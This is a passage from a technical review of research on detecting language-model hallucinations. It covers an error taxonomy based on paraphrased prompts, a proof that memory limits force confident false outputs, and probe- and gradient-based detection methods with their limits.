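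The result shows that errors based on strong associations can be detected even when the uncertainty of the original answer gives little warning, so the signal is not just the confidence of that answer. But because the method measures how the probabilities of two candidate answers change with the prompt, the signal could still be reducible to what the model would output under altered prompts.

### Errors that rephrasing corrects

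Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether a different prompt leads to the right answer. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. An error is a *semantic illusion* if at least one version produces the correct answer. If none does and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a *confabulation*. If none does but the model expresses uncertainty in at least one version, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

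| Type of wrong answer | Share | Share when one instruction allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

When an instruction allowed models to express uncertainty, they did so in place of most confabulations. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of the confabulations that remained, compared with 36% of semantic illusions, though results varied widely between detectors. The detectors with a correction step fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged and 2% of the confabulations. Among the uncertainty signals, only those from internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions.

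This division differs from the one between associated and unassociated errors. The Obama error is associated, and it would also be a semantic illusion if the model answered "Honolulu" when the question was worded differently. A persistent error could come from a missing fact or from a falsehood the model learned thoroughly, and errors from missing facts would probably be easier to detect from internal signals.

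A single correct response is also weak evidence of knowledge. A model that guesses correctly 5% of the time has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 independent attempts. For half of the semantic illusions, Gemma answered correctly in no more than 17% of paraphrases and Llama in no more than 13%, so some may be lucky guesses. Adding paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, although the labels were fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

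### Why limited memory produces confident errors

Confident errors need not come from misleading data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that a system with limited memory can do best by giving some false statements exactly the same confidence as facts. The argument has five steps:

1. Take a large set of plausible statements, a few of which are facts. The facts follow no pattern, like phone numbers, so the system can only memorise them.
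2. For any statement, the system returns a confidence score $x$ between 0 and 1. Its loss is $-\ln x$ on a fact and $-\ln(1-x)$ on a non-fact.
3. Let $\mu_K$ and $\mu_N$ be the distributions of scores for facts and non-facts. When facts are rare, the system needs at least $\mathrm{KL}(\mu_K\,\|\,\mu_N)$ bits of memory per fact.
4. This quantity is infinite if facts receive scores that non-facts never do. With limited memory, some non-facts must therefore share the scores of facts.
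5. The best solution gives every fact one high score $x^*$. It gives the same score to a fraction $q^*$ of non-facts and 0 to the rest, because an intermediate score would add to the loss without saving memory.

The memory needed per fact is then

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q^*}$$

With 10 bits per fact, one non-fact in 1,024 gets the same score as the facts, and each further bit halves that fraction. If there are a million plausible statements for every fact, about 977 non-facts per fact receive full confidence.

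The theorem proves that no method that reads only the confidence value can separate these errors from facts in this optimal system. As with associated errors, the pooled AUROC obscures this failure. With 10 bits per fact, confidence separates facts from all non-facts with an AUROC of 0.9995, but its AUROC is exactly 0.5 among statements with the high confidence value.

Guo and Li also trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. The models scored some false strings as high as true ones, as the theory predicts, but spread the scores out instead of using only two values. A language model fine-tuned on invented identification numbers or real book numbers stayed within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum.

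It is less clear whether hidden states could help. A probe that accepts or rejects statements is subject to the same memory limit, because it can use only what the model has stored. If the confidence score already makes the best possible use of that information, no probe can accept all the facts and fewer of the non-facts. But the theorem does not show that a real model's score does this. The weights could contain information about a fact that affects a hidden state but not the score. The theorem also excludes patterns among facts, but real facts have them, and a probe could use them to recognise an implausible answer.

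### Could better probes separate associated errors?

Cheang and colleagues' probes probably underestimate what hidden states contain. The near-zero silhouette coefficients do not rule out a strong signal, because they are based on distances across thousands of dimensions. Suppose that two groups have a standard deviation of one in each of 4,096 dimensions, and that their means differ by two in just one dimension. The silhouette coefficient is about 0.0002, but a probe that uses only that dimension has an AUROC of 0.92. Training a probe to isolate that dimension could take far more than 2,000 examples.

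The probes also read the model's state before it produced the answer. Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked better on the answer's own tokens, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma could reject some of its wrong answers in a second pass. A model that has just written "Chicago" may still hold "Honolulu" as a competing association, and the conflict could be easier to detect then. Cheang and colleagues tested only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four relations, so larger models might also show a clearer difference.

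More active measurements may help as well. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, argue that well-supported facts are less sensitive to disturbance than memorised errors. They compute the gradient $g$, which shows how small changes to the last block's parameters would affect the loss on the model's own answer. They then add noise to the input, compute a new gradient $g'$ and score the answer by

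$$\lVert g \rVert \,\big(1 - \cos(g, g')\big)$$

A high score suggests an error. The test used two Llama models and questions for which five sampled answers agreed in meaning. The score's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78. It was higher than that of six other methods in every case, though its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.005 to 0.12.

This score probably partly reflects output confidence. As the probability of an answer approaches 1, the gradient of its loss shrinks towards zero, and so does the factor $\lVert g \rVert$. Other things being equal, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.99 has a gradient about a tenth as long as one with 0.9. Agreement among five samples does not remove such differences, so the comparison should also include the probability of the answer's tokens. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method may flag rare but correct facts, which again makes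 it hard to tell truth from familiarity.

Even a better probe cannot distinguish a falsehood from a fact if the training data repeat both equally often and consistently, and nothing else the model has learned conflicts with the falsehood, because the model then has no basis for treating them differently. The Obama error is a more promising target for probes because the training data also contain his real birthplace. It is unknown how many associated errors are of this kind, since Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the models could produce the right answer under another wording.
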